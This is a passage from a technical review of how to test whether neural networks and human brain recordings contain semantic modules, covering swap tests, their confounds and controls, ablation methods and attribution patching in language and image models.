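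A subspace of the activity with several dimensions has no natural axes, so the result of a swap test depends on a choice of axes that has nothing to do with the network. Suppose two directions each have a tuning of 1 for people. Rotate them by 45 degrees, and one has a tuning of 1.41 and the other zero. The decoder's unswapped signal is 2 in both cases, but shuffling the original directions leaves it unchanged, while shuffling the rotated ones halves it on average. For a whole subspace, a comparison that rotation doesn't affect, such as one based on the distances between categories, is more suitable than swaps.

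Sparse autoencoders avoid this difficulty by learning individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Swapping these features assumes that the layer's activity is a sum of a few directions. It also assumes that the dictionary contains the right ones, which Shi and colleagues give reasons to doubt. A sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several. If these near-copies join the same module, swapping them will do little damage and produce a false positive. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points also scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Anyone who runs the swap test on learned features should therefore repeat it with a nearly random dictionary.

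Individual learned features can also respond to more than one meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that 18 to 36 per cent of the features in sparse autoencoders blended different senses of a word, such as the two meanings of "bank". Much of the apparent mixing of concepts in language models is a response to a shared word form. A swap test on text should therefore represent each category with different words in the training and test sets.

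### Mixed responses in the brain

Neurons in the human brain also show mixed selectivity. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes recordings from 498 neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for memory. While 15 people with epilepsy listened to 47 minutes of spoken stories, individual neurons responded to many unrelated words.

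The researchers looked for groups of related responses and found thirteen components, which they call modules. Each component gives a weight to every neuron in the population, so the modules do not divide the neurons into separate groups. For each component, the researchers took the highest-scoring words and compared their average distance in meaning with that of randomly chosen words. The highest-scoring words were closer in meaning than chance in one component, no different in eight, and further apart in four. Grouping neural activity by its own structure therefore did not usually produce groups with a common subject.

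Some of the evidence about single neurons is less direct because it relies on predicted responses. To map a neuron's preferences, the researchers fitted its responses to numerical descriptions of words from GPT-2 and then predicted its response to 50,000 nouns. A linear fit can give high predictions for words that have little in common, so the maps may exaggerate how much a neuron responds to unrelated words. The researchers report that their results also held with a method that favours sparser tuning.

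Other studies find that many neurons mix different kinds of information. In marmosets, *Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation* reports that of the 174 hippocampal neurons that encoded at least one variable, such as place, view or head direction, 162 encoded more than one. In humans, *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* describes neurons that represented one feature in a memory task and an apparently unrelated one in a navigation task. A module that passes the test in one task might therefore fail it in another.

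But the brain keeps some information separate. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that separate groups of neurons work together to link an item with its context. Some neurons may also appear mixed because of the categories the experimenter chose. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* shows a neuron that responded to pictures of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* A test with separate categories for people and objects would classify this neuron as mixed, although it may have been responding to a single association.

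These results do not carry over directly to the swaps of Chapeton and colleagues, whose neurons came from the outer side of the temporal lobe. They do mean that mixed units are a reason to be cautious about negative results in both brains and artificial networks, not a reason to limit the test to brains.

### Sign and scale

A reversed sign can hide the similarity between two units. Whether the sign is arbitrary depends on the type of unit, and the clearest way to tell is to check which changes leave the network's output the same.

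Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights changes the sign of its activity but leaves the network's output the same. A module of twenty tanh units therefore has 2²⁰ (more than a million) equivalent versions. If all its units respond more strongly to people and someone reverses ten of them in this way, the module fails the swap test, as the earlier module with balanced signs did. This is a false negative, because the network still computes the same function.

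A ReLU unit's output is never negative, so reversing its sign would change the network. *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026) points out that a ReLU unit's activity is easy to interpret as a neuron's firing rate. This type of unit is the closest match to the units in the original experiment, but the scale of its output is as arbitrary as its connection strengths.

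The residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is the most difficult case. It is a running total that each block reads and adds to. No activation function acts on its individual units, so researchers can rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate without changing the network's output, at least if the normalisation step depends only on the total length of the activity. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, expected units in the residual stream to be unusually polysemantic and recommended paying close attention to the units inside the blocks.

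| Type of unit | Can its sign be arbitrary? | Can its scale be arbitrary? | Can the axes be arbitrary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | Yes | No |
| tanh | Yes | No | No |
| Residual stream | Yes | Only for all units together | Yes |

This table follows from the arithmetic of the units rather than from experiments with swaps. As a simple control, researchers can make several copies of the network, change each in a way that leaves its output the same, and run the test on all of them. They would reverse the signs of random tanh units, rescale ReLU units, and apply random rotations to the residual stream. If the results differ, the test is responding to arbitrary features of the units. Standardising each unit removes the effect of scale, and for sign and rotation, researchers can use one of the measures that ignore them.

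### Depth

Different layers of a network usually respond to different things. Voss and colleagues describe image networks in which the first layer has filters for edges and colour, later layers have detectors for curves, fur and eyes, and layers after those have detectors for complex shapes. A partition that mainly separates early from late layers could therefore pass the swap test even if its groups reflect nothing beyond the layers.

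Suppose the 20 units of an early layer respond slightly more to places, perhaps because buildings have many straight edges, and have a tuning of −0.3. The 20 units of a later layer respond slightly more to people and have a tuning of 0.3. With σ = 2, a decoder trained on either layer is 75 per cent accurate, and shuffling the units within that layer doesn't change its accuracy. If the decoder is given activity from the other layer instead, accuracy falls to 25 per cent. Random groups that draw equally from both layers have an average tuning near zero, so shuffling units within a group and swapping in activity from the other group give similar results. The partition therefore beats the random baseline by about 50 points, even though it only separates the early layer from the later one.

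The solution is to partition each layer separately and swap units only within that layer. If a module has to span several layers, each random group should take as many units from each layer as the module does. In the example, the matched random groups would be identical to the modules, so the false advantage would disappear.

The opposite error can also occur when a network carries the same information at every depth but in different forms. Saha and colleagues used linear maps to separate grammar from meaning in every layer of GPT-2 XL, but a decoder with fixed weights may still fail when it gets activity from another layer. If a module spans several layers, swapping activity between its layers could therefore do great damage even if all its units serve the same purpose.

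### Shared filters and shared positions

A convolutional layer with 512 channels and a 14 by 14 grid of positions has 100,352 units if researchers count every position in every channel, but it has only 512 different filters. If each channel forms a module, its 196 units have almost the same tuning because they share weights. Swapping units within a module therefore does little damage, and swapping them across modules does more. This would be true of almost any convolutional network, including an untrained one, so the positive result is not evidence of learned organisation.

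Units at the same position all receive input from the same patch of the image, and a partition based on correlations can group them for that reason alone. If people usually appear in the centre of the photographs and buildings fill the whole frame, a module of central units will seem to specialise in people. Researchers can detect this by shifting each photograph a random distance and checking whether the apparent specialisation disappears.

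Averaging each channel over all positions, as in the design for an image classifier, deals with both problems but discards information about where in the image a channel responded. Researchers who need that information should keep all the units of a channel together when they form random groups, and count each channel as one independent unit.

Filter size can also make units in a module alike. InceptionV1, an image classifier, divides its layers into branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. The designers fixed these branches before training, so the units' responses could not have influenced the grouping. Voss and colleagues found all 30 curve-related features of one layer in a single branch, which had 96 of the layer's 480 channels. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 10²⁰.

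That calculation presumably treats the features as independent, although curve detectors at different angles may develop together. The branch also had larger filters than its neighbours, and larger filters may simply be better for detecting curves. Voss and colleagues give good reason to doubt that filter size is the whole explanation. In the previous layer, the branch with the same filter size specialised in telling colour from black and white, and contained all nine of the layer's detectors for this. A swap test should still compare branches with equal filter sizes where possible.

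### Many units and no noise

The modules in the temporal lobe contained few neurons, and these fired slowly. Even a large study of human neurons, *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019), recorded 4,917 units from 25 patients, or about 200 per patient. An artificial layer can have many thousands of units, and a decoder can combine very weak signals from them to be right almost every time.

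This makes modules hard to compare. Suppose every unit has a tuning of 0.1 in module A and 0.08 in module B, and σ is 2. Using A's decoder in the simple model gives the following accuracies.

| Units per module | After a within-module swap | After an across-module swap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.8% | 57.1% | 1.7 points |
| 400 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 5.3 points |
| 4,000 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 points |

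The difference in tuning is the same in every row. With 4,000 units, accuracy after both swaps is so close to perfect that the difference between them almost disappears, producing a false negative. Researchers can recognise this problem when nearly every module decodes the category almost perfectly, even after swaps. They should then draw fewer units from each module until accuracy without a swap is about 80 per cent.

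The simple model gives each unit its own independent noise. Most artificial networks have no noise at test time, so they give the same response every time an image is presented. All the variation within a category therefore comes from differences between images, and many units share that variation. A decoder can also exploit tiny differences in activity that noise would hide in a recorded neuron. Researchers can add random noise to each standardised unit to test whether the result depends on such differences. There is no correct amount to add, so they should report results at several noise levels and use the same levels for the random partitions.

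Repeated images can also greatly inflate a decoder's accuracy. A network gives the same response every time it is shown an image, whereas a patient's neurons vary from one showing to the next. If copies of an image appear in both the training and the test set, a decoder can therefore succeed on the network's responses by remembering the image. Reber and colleagues used 100 images in ten categories and tested decoders on examples that they had not used for training, which is good practice with neurons but becomes essential with artificial units.

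### Training on the tested labels

An image classifier may have been trained to sort pictures into almost exactly the four categories used in an experiment, whereas people's temporal lobes do not develop this way. Training gives units that support the same label similar roles, particularly in the last layers, so modules may pass the swap test only for the categories in the training labels. This similarity is real, but it is weak evidence that the network tends to organise information into semantic modules.

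Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is necessary, but it can't show whether a difference comes from the labels or the images, because the untrained network has learned from neither. A better comparison is a network trained on the same images without labels, or with labels for something else. For example, the face network of Blauch and colleagues could separate scenes from objects, although it had been trained to distinguish only faces.

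Saha and colleagues tested models trained without labels, including a vision transformer trained with DINO. When they divided its activity into sets of whole units, the style ratio was 1.7 and the content ratio was 1.4. For an ordinary vision transformer in the same size class, both were close to 1. With the general linear map, the style and content ratios were 14.0 and 7.7 for the DINO model, and 11.8 and 2.8 for the ordinary one. Separating content from style therefore does not require labels. But "content" here meant the same scene in a different style rather than a category such as animals, and the two models may differ in more than their use of labels.

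Voss and colleagues provide similar evidence for simpler features. The first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier with two branches, develops edge filters without colour in one branch and colour detectors in the other. The same division appeared when they trained networks to recognise places instead of objects, so it is unlikely to come from a particular set of labels. The result applies only to early layers.

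To test categories that a network has never trained on, researchers could leave some categories out of the training labels and use only those categories for the swaps. They would also have to check that the training images don't show them. A network that has learned to name dog breeds has probably seen many of the dogs' owners, and may have learned to detect people because they often appear next to dogs. If the advantage over random partitions remains for categories missing from both the labels and the images, the labels cannot explain it.

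### Symptoms and controls

A real network can have several of these problems at once, and a false positive from one can cancel a false negative from another, so researchers should apply the controls together.

| Confound | Likely error | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed selectivity | False negative | Decoders work well, but the gap between swaps is no larger than for random groups | Look for separation after a rotation or linear map, with shuffled labels as a check |
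| Superposition | False negative | Linear decoders fail where nonlinear ones succeed | Use learned sparse features, and repeat with a nearly random dictionary |
| Directions fitted to the categories | False positive | A large gap also appears after fitting to shuffled labels, or vanishes for new categories | Choose directions without the tested categories |
| Arbitrary sign | False negative | Reversing signs changes the result but not the network's output | Use a measure that ignores sign |
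| Arbitrary scale | False positive | The gap shrinks when units have equal scales | Standardise each unit on the training images |
| Depth | Usually a false positive | Modules follow layers | Partition and swap within one layer, or match random groups by layer |
| Shared filters | False positive | Modules follow channels, and untrained networks also pass | Average over positions, or keep channels whole in random groups |
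| Shared positions | False positive | The gap vanishes when the images move | Average over positions, or shift the images |
| Too many units | False negative | Accuracy is near 100 per cent even after swaps | Draw fewer units per module |
| No noise | Either | The result changes when units receive slight noise | Report several noise levels, and never repeat an image across training and test sets |
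| Training on the tested labels | False positive | The gap appears only for trained categories | Test untrained networks, networks trained without labels, and new categories |

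## Checking whether a module does what its information suggests

A module can pass the swap test, and every control for it, without contributing anything to the network's output. The test's decoder is separate from the network, and the network's later layers may not use the information the decoder finds. To find out, researchers have to change the units' activity and measure the effect on the output. Chapeton and colleagues only recorded their patients' neurons, so they could not check this.

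### Information that a network does not use

A network trained to classify photographs as indoor or outdoor might have a unit that responds strongly to people, because people appear in many of the pictures. If all the unit's outgoing weights are zero, a decoder can still detect from its activity whether a person is present, but removing the unit does not change the network's output.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a way to test whether a language model uses a property that can be decoded from its activity. The researchers trained a decoder to read a property, such as a word's part of speech. They then removed the information the decoder relied on and measured how well the model still predicted words. They found that a property could be easy to decode even though the model did not use it for prediction.

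Removing any property can damage performance to some degree. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore lists two further checks. Removing the same amount of random information should do less harm, and adding the property back should restore most of the performance. A negative result is also hard to interpret if the procedure removes only what a linear decoder can extract, as in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), because the model may extract the property in some other way.

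Removing a unit can also have no effect because another unit does the same job. Suppose two units each output 1 for people and 0 for places, and the next layer answers "person" if their sum is above 0.5. Removing one unit still leaves a sum of 1 for people, so the answer is still right, but removing both makes the network fail. *Shannon observables* (2025) points out that once a unit's activity is constant, later layers have at most the information that the remaining units carry. In this example, the remaining unit carries all the information needed to tell people from places.

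The opposite error is also possible. If a unit always outputs 1 and the next layer has learned to subtract that 1, setting the unit to 0 shifts every sum and may ruin the network's accuracy, even though the unit carries no information.

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, studied these disagreements in a network whose organisation they knew in advance. They trained ten networks, each with two hidden units, to recognise one handwritten digit each, and joined them into a composite network with 20 hidden units. They then measured how much information about each digit passed from the image to the output through a set of units. The measure identified the right pairs, but it also flagged a unit that seemed to relay information about the digit 1 but turned out to be entirely redundant.

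When Hintze and Adami knocked out sets of units, the information that a set relayed explained at least 75 per cent of the variation in the damage. In an ordinary network of the same size, trained on all ten digits at once, it explained as little as 45 per cent, most likely because training had spread the information over many units. So even a measure designed to follow information to the output predicted the damage imperfectly.

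Redundancy is a particular concern for modules that pass the swap test, because their units can stand in for one another. Removing the units one at a time may not hurt performance even if the network depends on the module as a whole, so researchers should remove all of them together.

### Ablation and its controls

In an ablation, researchers have to replace the activity they remove with something else. Zero is the simplest choice, but it causes the problem with the constant unit. Replacing each unit's activity with its average avoids that problem, though several units held at their averages may form a combination that never occurs in normal use. Using the unit's activity on a different input keeps each value realistic, but it can give the network false information instead of only removing information.

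Large ablations usually do some damage, whatever replaces the ablated activations, so researchers need to compare them with ablations of random sets of the same size. The random sets should also come from the same layers. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that neurons with more information about the class seemed to harm classification when it ranked all the neurons in a network together, but generally helped when it ranked each layer separately.

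In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used random controls to test whether language models have units that specialise in language. They borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They showed each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, and selected the units that showed the strongest increase in activity for the sentences relative to the strings.

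Ablating the top 1 per cent of these units left the models unable to continue "The quick brown fox". Gemma-2B produced nonsensical fragments, but when 1 per cent of its other units were ablated at random instead, it wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb". On three language benchmarks, ablating only the top 0.125 per cent lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The pattern held in all ten models. However, the random units came from anywhere else in the model, so they were not matched to the language units by layer or activity level.

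This comparison shows that the selected units matter for language, but they could matter just as much for everything else. Neuroscientists address this problem by looking for a double dissociation, the pattern that Saha and colleagues' index measures. Suppose removing module A lowers accuracy on task 1 from 90 to 60 per cent and leaves task 2 at 90. Task 1 may simply be more fragile, so almost any damage would affect it first. But if removing module B instead lowers accuracy on task 2 and spares task 1, fragility cannot explain both results.

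AlKhamissi and colleagues did not find language to be separate in this sense. They write that a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so cannot do any task given in words. By contrast, people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs.

The researchers also looked for units that specialise in reasoning. They compared hard with easy arithmetic, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating the resulting units had the expected selective effect on mathematics in three of ten models, and on questions about beliefs in four of ten. The method selects units that respond differently to two kinds of text but does not check whether the output depends on them, so some of the failures may have occurred because the units carry information the model does not use. The failures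 could also be due to the small belief test, which had only ten stories of each kind, or to the size of the models, which had at most 13 billion parameters.

### From known tasks to neurons

Han and colleagues looked for double dissociations on a larger scale. Unlike the swap test, their method started with tasks, which they sorted by the brain network thought to support them. They then found the neurons that mattered for each task and checked whether tasks of the same kind relied on the same neurons.

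They used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on the physical world and 9 on social situations. They note that many of these tasks have not been tested in brain scanners, so the grouping is partly a hypothesis. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

Every problem came in two versions that differed in a small detail and had different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", while "The key on the table" requires "is". One could test a neuron by running the first version, giving the neuron the activity it has in the second, and measuring how far the model's preference for "are" falls. But these models have over a million neurons, so testing each one this way would take over a million runs per pair.

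Attribution patching estimates the effect for all the neurons at once:

1. Run both versions and record each neuron's activity at the last word before the answer.
2. Measure the model's preference as the difference between the scores it gives to "are" and "is".
3. Calculate each neuron's gradient, which is the change in this preference per unit of change in the neuron's activity, for very small changes.
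4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's two activities.
5. Add up the results over all the pairs in a task, and keep the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest totals.

Three invented neurons illustrate the fourth step.

| Neuron | Activity for "keys" | Activity for "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

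A decoder could tell singular from plural equally well from P or Q, but Q does not affect the verb. R affects the verb but does not distinguish the two sentences, so the method would select only P. The method assumes that a neuron's effect changes linearly with its activity. If the preference for "are" stopped rising once a neuron's activity passed 2, the gradient at 3 would be zero and the method would miss that neuron.

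The researchers compared pairs of tasks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, each list had 1,311 neurons. At these averages, two tasks would share about 300 neurons if they were in the same domain and about 76 if they were in different domains. Two random lists would share only one or two, so even tasks in different domains have far more neurons in common than expected by chance. However, most of the neurons on each list differ, even for tasks in the same domain.

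The researchers then let an algorithm sort the tasks into four clusters by their overlap, and compared the clusters with the four domains. Their measure was the adjusted Rand index, which starts from the share of task pairs that two groupings treat alike, either together in both or apart in both. It is

(actual share − share expected by chance) / (highest possible share − share expected by chance),

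so it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The result was 0.78. The clusters clearly follow the domains, though the researchers had fixed their number at four. The clusters also consist of tasks, so this result does not show that an algorithm would find the same divisions by partitioning the neurons.

### Damage within and across domains

Because attribution patching is an approximation, Han and colleagues also ablated the neurons. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks, they took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for the first task and tested the model on the second, replacing those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the other version of the problem.

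| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
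| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

These results are double dissociations between several domains, and the overall difference appeared in each of the six models. But the average loss of 25.9 points within domains depends heavily on formal reasoning. That domain has 20 of the 46 tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains, and its nine arithmetic tasks include the same kinds of sum in digits and in words. If every domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be about 19 points, still roughly eight times the loss across domains. For social reasoning, the difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.074 when the researchers ablated social neurons and tested other domains, and p = 0.146 when they ablated other domains' neurons and tested social reasoning).

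The size of the losses also depends on the kind of replacement. The researchers compared three kinds in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the points lost within the domain, then the points lost in the other domains.

| Domain | Activity from the other version | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
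| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Activity from the other version pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so it does much more damage than removing information. With the other two replacements, the models lost less than 9 points even within a domain. The selectivity appears under all three replacements, but the larger figures overstate how much the network depends on these neurons.

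The groups also have no clear boundary. When the researchers ablated the top 5 per cent of neurons in this model instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the loss across domains rose from 2 to 17 points, and the loss within domains rose from 18 to 43.

Han and colleagues used neurons from other domains as controls instead of random neurons. This is a demanding comparison because the controls are equal in number and include only neurons that matter for some task. But adding random controls would have shown whether the 2.5 points lost across domains come from losing mechanisms the domains share or from losing any neurons at all.

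Han and colleagues' results for language also seem to contradict those of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing without their language units. The two methods select different parts of a model. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with nonsense, which finds units that respond to almost any sentence, including a sum written in words. Han and colleagues compared "keys" with "key", which finds neurons that help choose a verb, and a model can lose those and still understand the question. AlKhamissi and colleagues also ablated a share of units ten times as large, and took them from the residual stream, which feeds into all later layers. The choice of replacement value for ablated units is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since setting Han and colleagues' language neurons to zero hardly affected other domains either.

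### Shared vocabulary and shared answers

Tasks in the same domain tend to use the same words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings. A model might therefore use the same neurons for two social tasks because both mention people, without having separate machinery for social reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this objection by repeating the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions of a problem right 77 per cent of the time on the language tasks, but only 3 to 9 per cent of the time on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Overlap was 0.37 standard deviations higher within domains than across them, compared with at least 0.68 in every large model. Without the language tasks, this difference fell to 0.17. GPT-2 can represent words about people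 and objects, so the researchers conclude that vocabulary alone does not produce the separation.

This rules out the possibility that the prompts would produce the same result in any model, but it is weaker evidence about the large models. GPT-2 scored below chance because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions. Attribution patching identifies neurons that make the answers differ, so there was little for it to identify. GPT-2 also represents meaning less richly than a model hundreds of times its size, and the large models' richer representations of vocabulary might explain why their domains separate.

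The researchers' other control deals with this more directly. They measured how similar the prompts were in four ways, grouped the tasks by each measure, and compared the resulting groups with the four domains.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Adjusted Rand index | Domain effect after allowing for this similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
| Sentence meaning (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
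| Word meaning (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The last column shows, in standard deviations, how much more two tasks in the same domain overlap than two equally similar tasks in different domains. The difference is above zero in every row, so similar prompts do not explain the whole result. But it is much smaller after controlling for sentence meaning, which suggests meaning accounts for a good part of it. A better measure of meaning than SBERT, which is a fairly small model, might account for more.

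All four measures compare the prompts and leave out the answers. Attribution patching measures activity just before the answer, so it could select neurons that only make the model more likely to produce a number. Most of the arithmetic tasks would share such neurons, whether or not the model used the same neurons to calculate. The overlap between sums in digits and sums in words is evidence against this explanation, because "37" and "thirty-seven" are different outputs, but it doesn't rule out neurons that promote numbers in general.

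The prompt format could also matter. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the social tasks include two solved examples before the question. Physical reasoning had the highest overlap with other domains, possibly because of this shared layout. The researchers could check by comparing the physical tasks with the social tasks that use the layout and, separately, with those that don't.

### Communities of weight matrices

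Bhandari and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to label each question in 174 sets of multiple-choice questions with the skills it required, chosen from 53 cognitive skills such as planning and empathy. They then pruned a model separately for each set and counted the weights left in each weight matrix. They combined the labels and counts to estimate how much each matrix mattered for each skill, and linked matrices that mattered for the same skills.

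The resulting communities had different mixtures of skills, but this is a weak result because the links were already based on the matrices' skills. The researchers also grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on and compared these groups with four standard categories: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. This was a stronger test because the groups were formed without using the categories, and the agreement was close to chance.

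The training experiment compared communities with random sets that had the same number and types of matrices, each taken from one or two layers away. Training a community changed the weights more than training a random set did, but didn't give clearly higher accuracy. Training all the matrices worked best.

| | Han and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One neuron | One weight matrix |
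| Models | 24 to 123 billion parameters | About 7 billion parameters |
| Source of the categories | Tasks chosen for each domain | Skill labels from ChatGPT 3.5 |
| Intervention | Ablation | Further training |
| Control | Neurons from other domains | Matrices from nearby layers |
| Agreement with the categories (adjusted Rand index) | 0.78 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

The size of the units could explain much of the disagreement. Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four domains concentrated in the same middle and late layers. A weight matrix in one of those layers serves many neurons from each domain, so it will appear to matter for every domain even if each neuron in the layer is specialised. Both findings could then be true of the same model. Han and colleagues could test this by adding up their existing attribution scores within each matrix and sorting the tasks again. If the index fell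 from 0.78 to near zero, the size of the units would be enough to explain the disagreement.

Ablation shows what a network already relies on, whereas further training shows what a part of it can learn, including skills that part played no role in before. Matrices in neighbouring layers may do similar work, so such a close control may hide a real difference. Each validation set had 100 questions, which gives a score near 50 per cent a standard error of 5 points, so a small advantage would have been hard to detect.

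The skill labels are probably less reliable than tasks designed for a single domain, since one question may require reading, memory and reasoning. Smaller models may also be less specialised, as the GPT-2 result suggests, but neither group ran its method on the other's models. Bhandari and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that whole weight matrices do not divide by cognitive skill, but weak evidence about whether neurons do.

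### Circuits for single categories

Image classifiers are closer to the original experiment, because their categories are things in pictures. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) looked for the part of AlexNet that computes each of its 1,000 categories. They scored every connection by its estimated contribution to a category's output unit, again using activity multiplied by a gradient. They then removed connections, starting with the lowest scores, until the remaining circuit was no longer an adequate substitute for the full network.

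Ablation tests whether the network needs a set of units, whereas this method tests whether a circuit is enough by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws a similar distinction between removing information and patching it in. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if another part of the network can do the same job.

On new images, the circuits kept 90.9 per cent of the full network's accuracy with an average of 45.3 per cent of the connections removed. Some pairs of categories had very different circuits, but most had highly similar ones. Part of this similarity comes from the circuits' size, because two random sets that each keep 55 per cent of the connections would have a Jaccard index of about 0.38. The overlap should therefore be compared with that of random circuits of the same size in each layer.

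A circuit that contains more than half the network is too large to be usefully called a module. Categories may have separate groups of units near the output but share most of the earlier computation. A module that passes the swap test for people could therefore be the last step of a computation that depends on the whole network.

### Ablating a module that has passed the swap test

Nobody has yet combined the two methods, but doing so would be simple in the image classifier described earlier. Suppose module A has 60 channels that respond alike to people, and module B has 60 that respond alike to places. Researchers would replace the activity of A's channels with its average and measure the network's accuracy on new pictures of each category. They would then do the same with B, and with 1,000 random sets of 60 similarly active channels from the same layer.

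If removing A harmed the recognition of people more than removing almost any of the random sets did, removing B did the same for places, and neither removal did much harm to the other category, the network would depend on each module for its own category. If removing A did no more harm than removing a random set, the network might not be using A's information, or might have the same information elsewhere. Researchers could investigate by training a new decoder on the remaining channels. If the new decoder recognised people much less well than before, those channels could not fully replace A, and the network was probably not using the information that only A carried. If it did just as well, researchers would have to remove A and the other channels that carry the information before concluding anything about its role.
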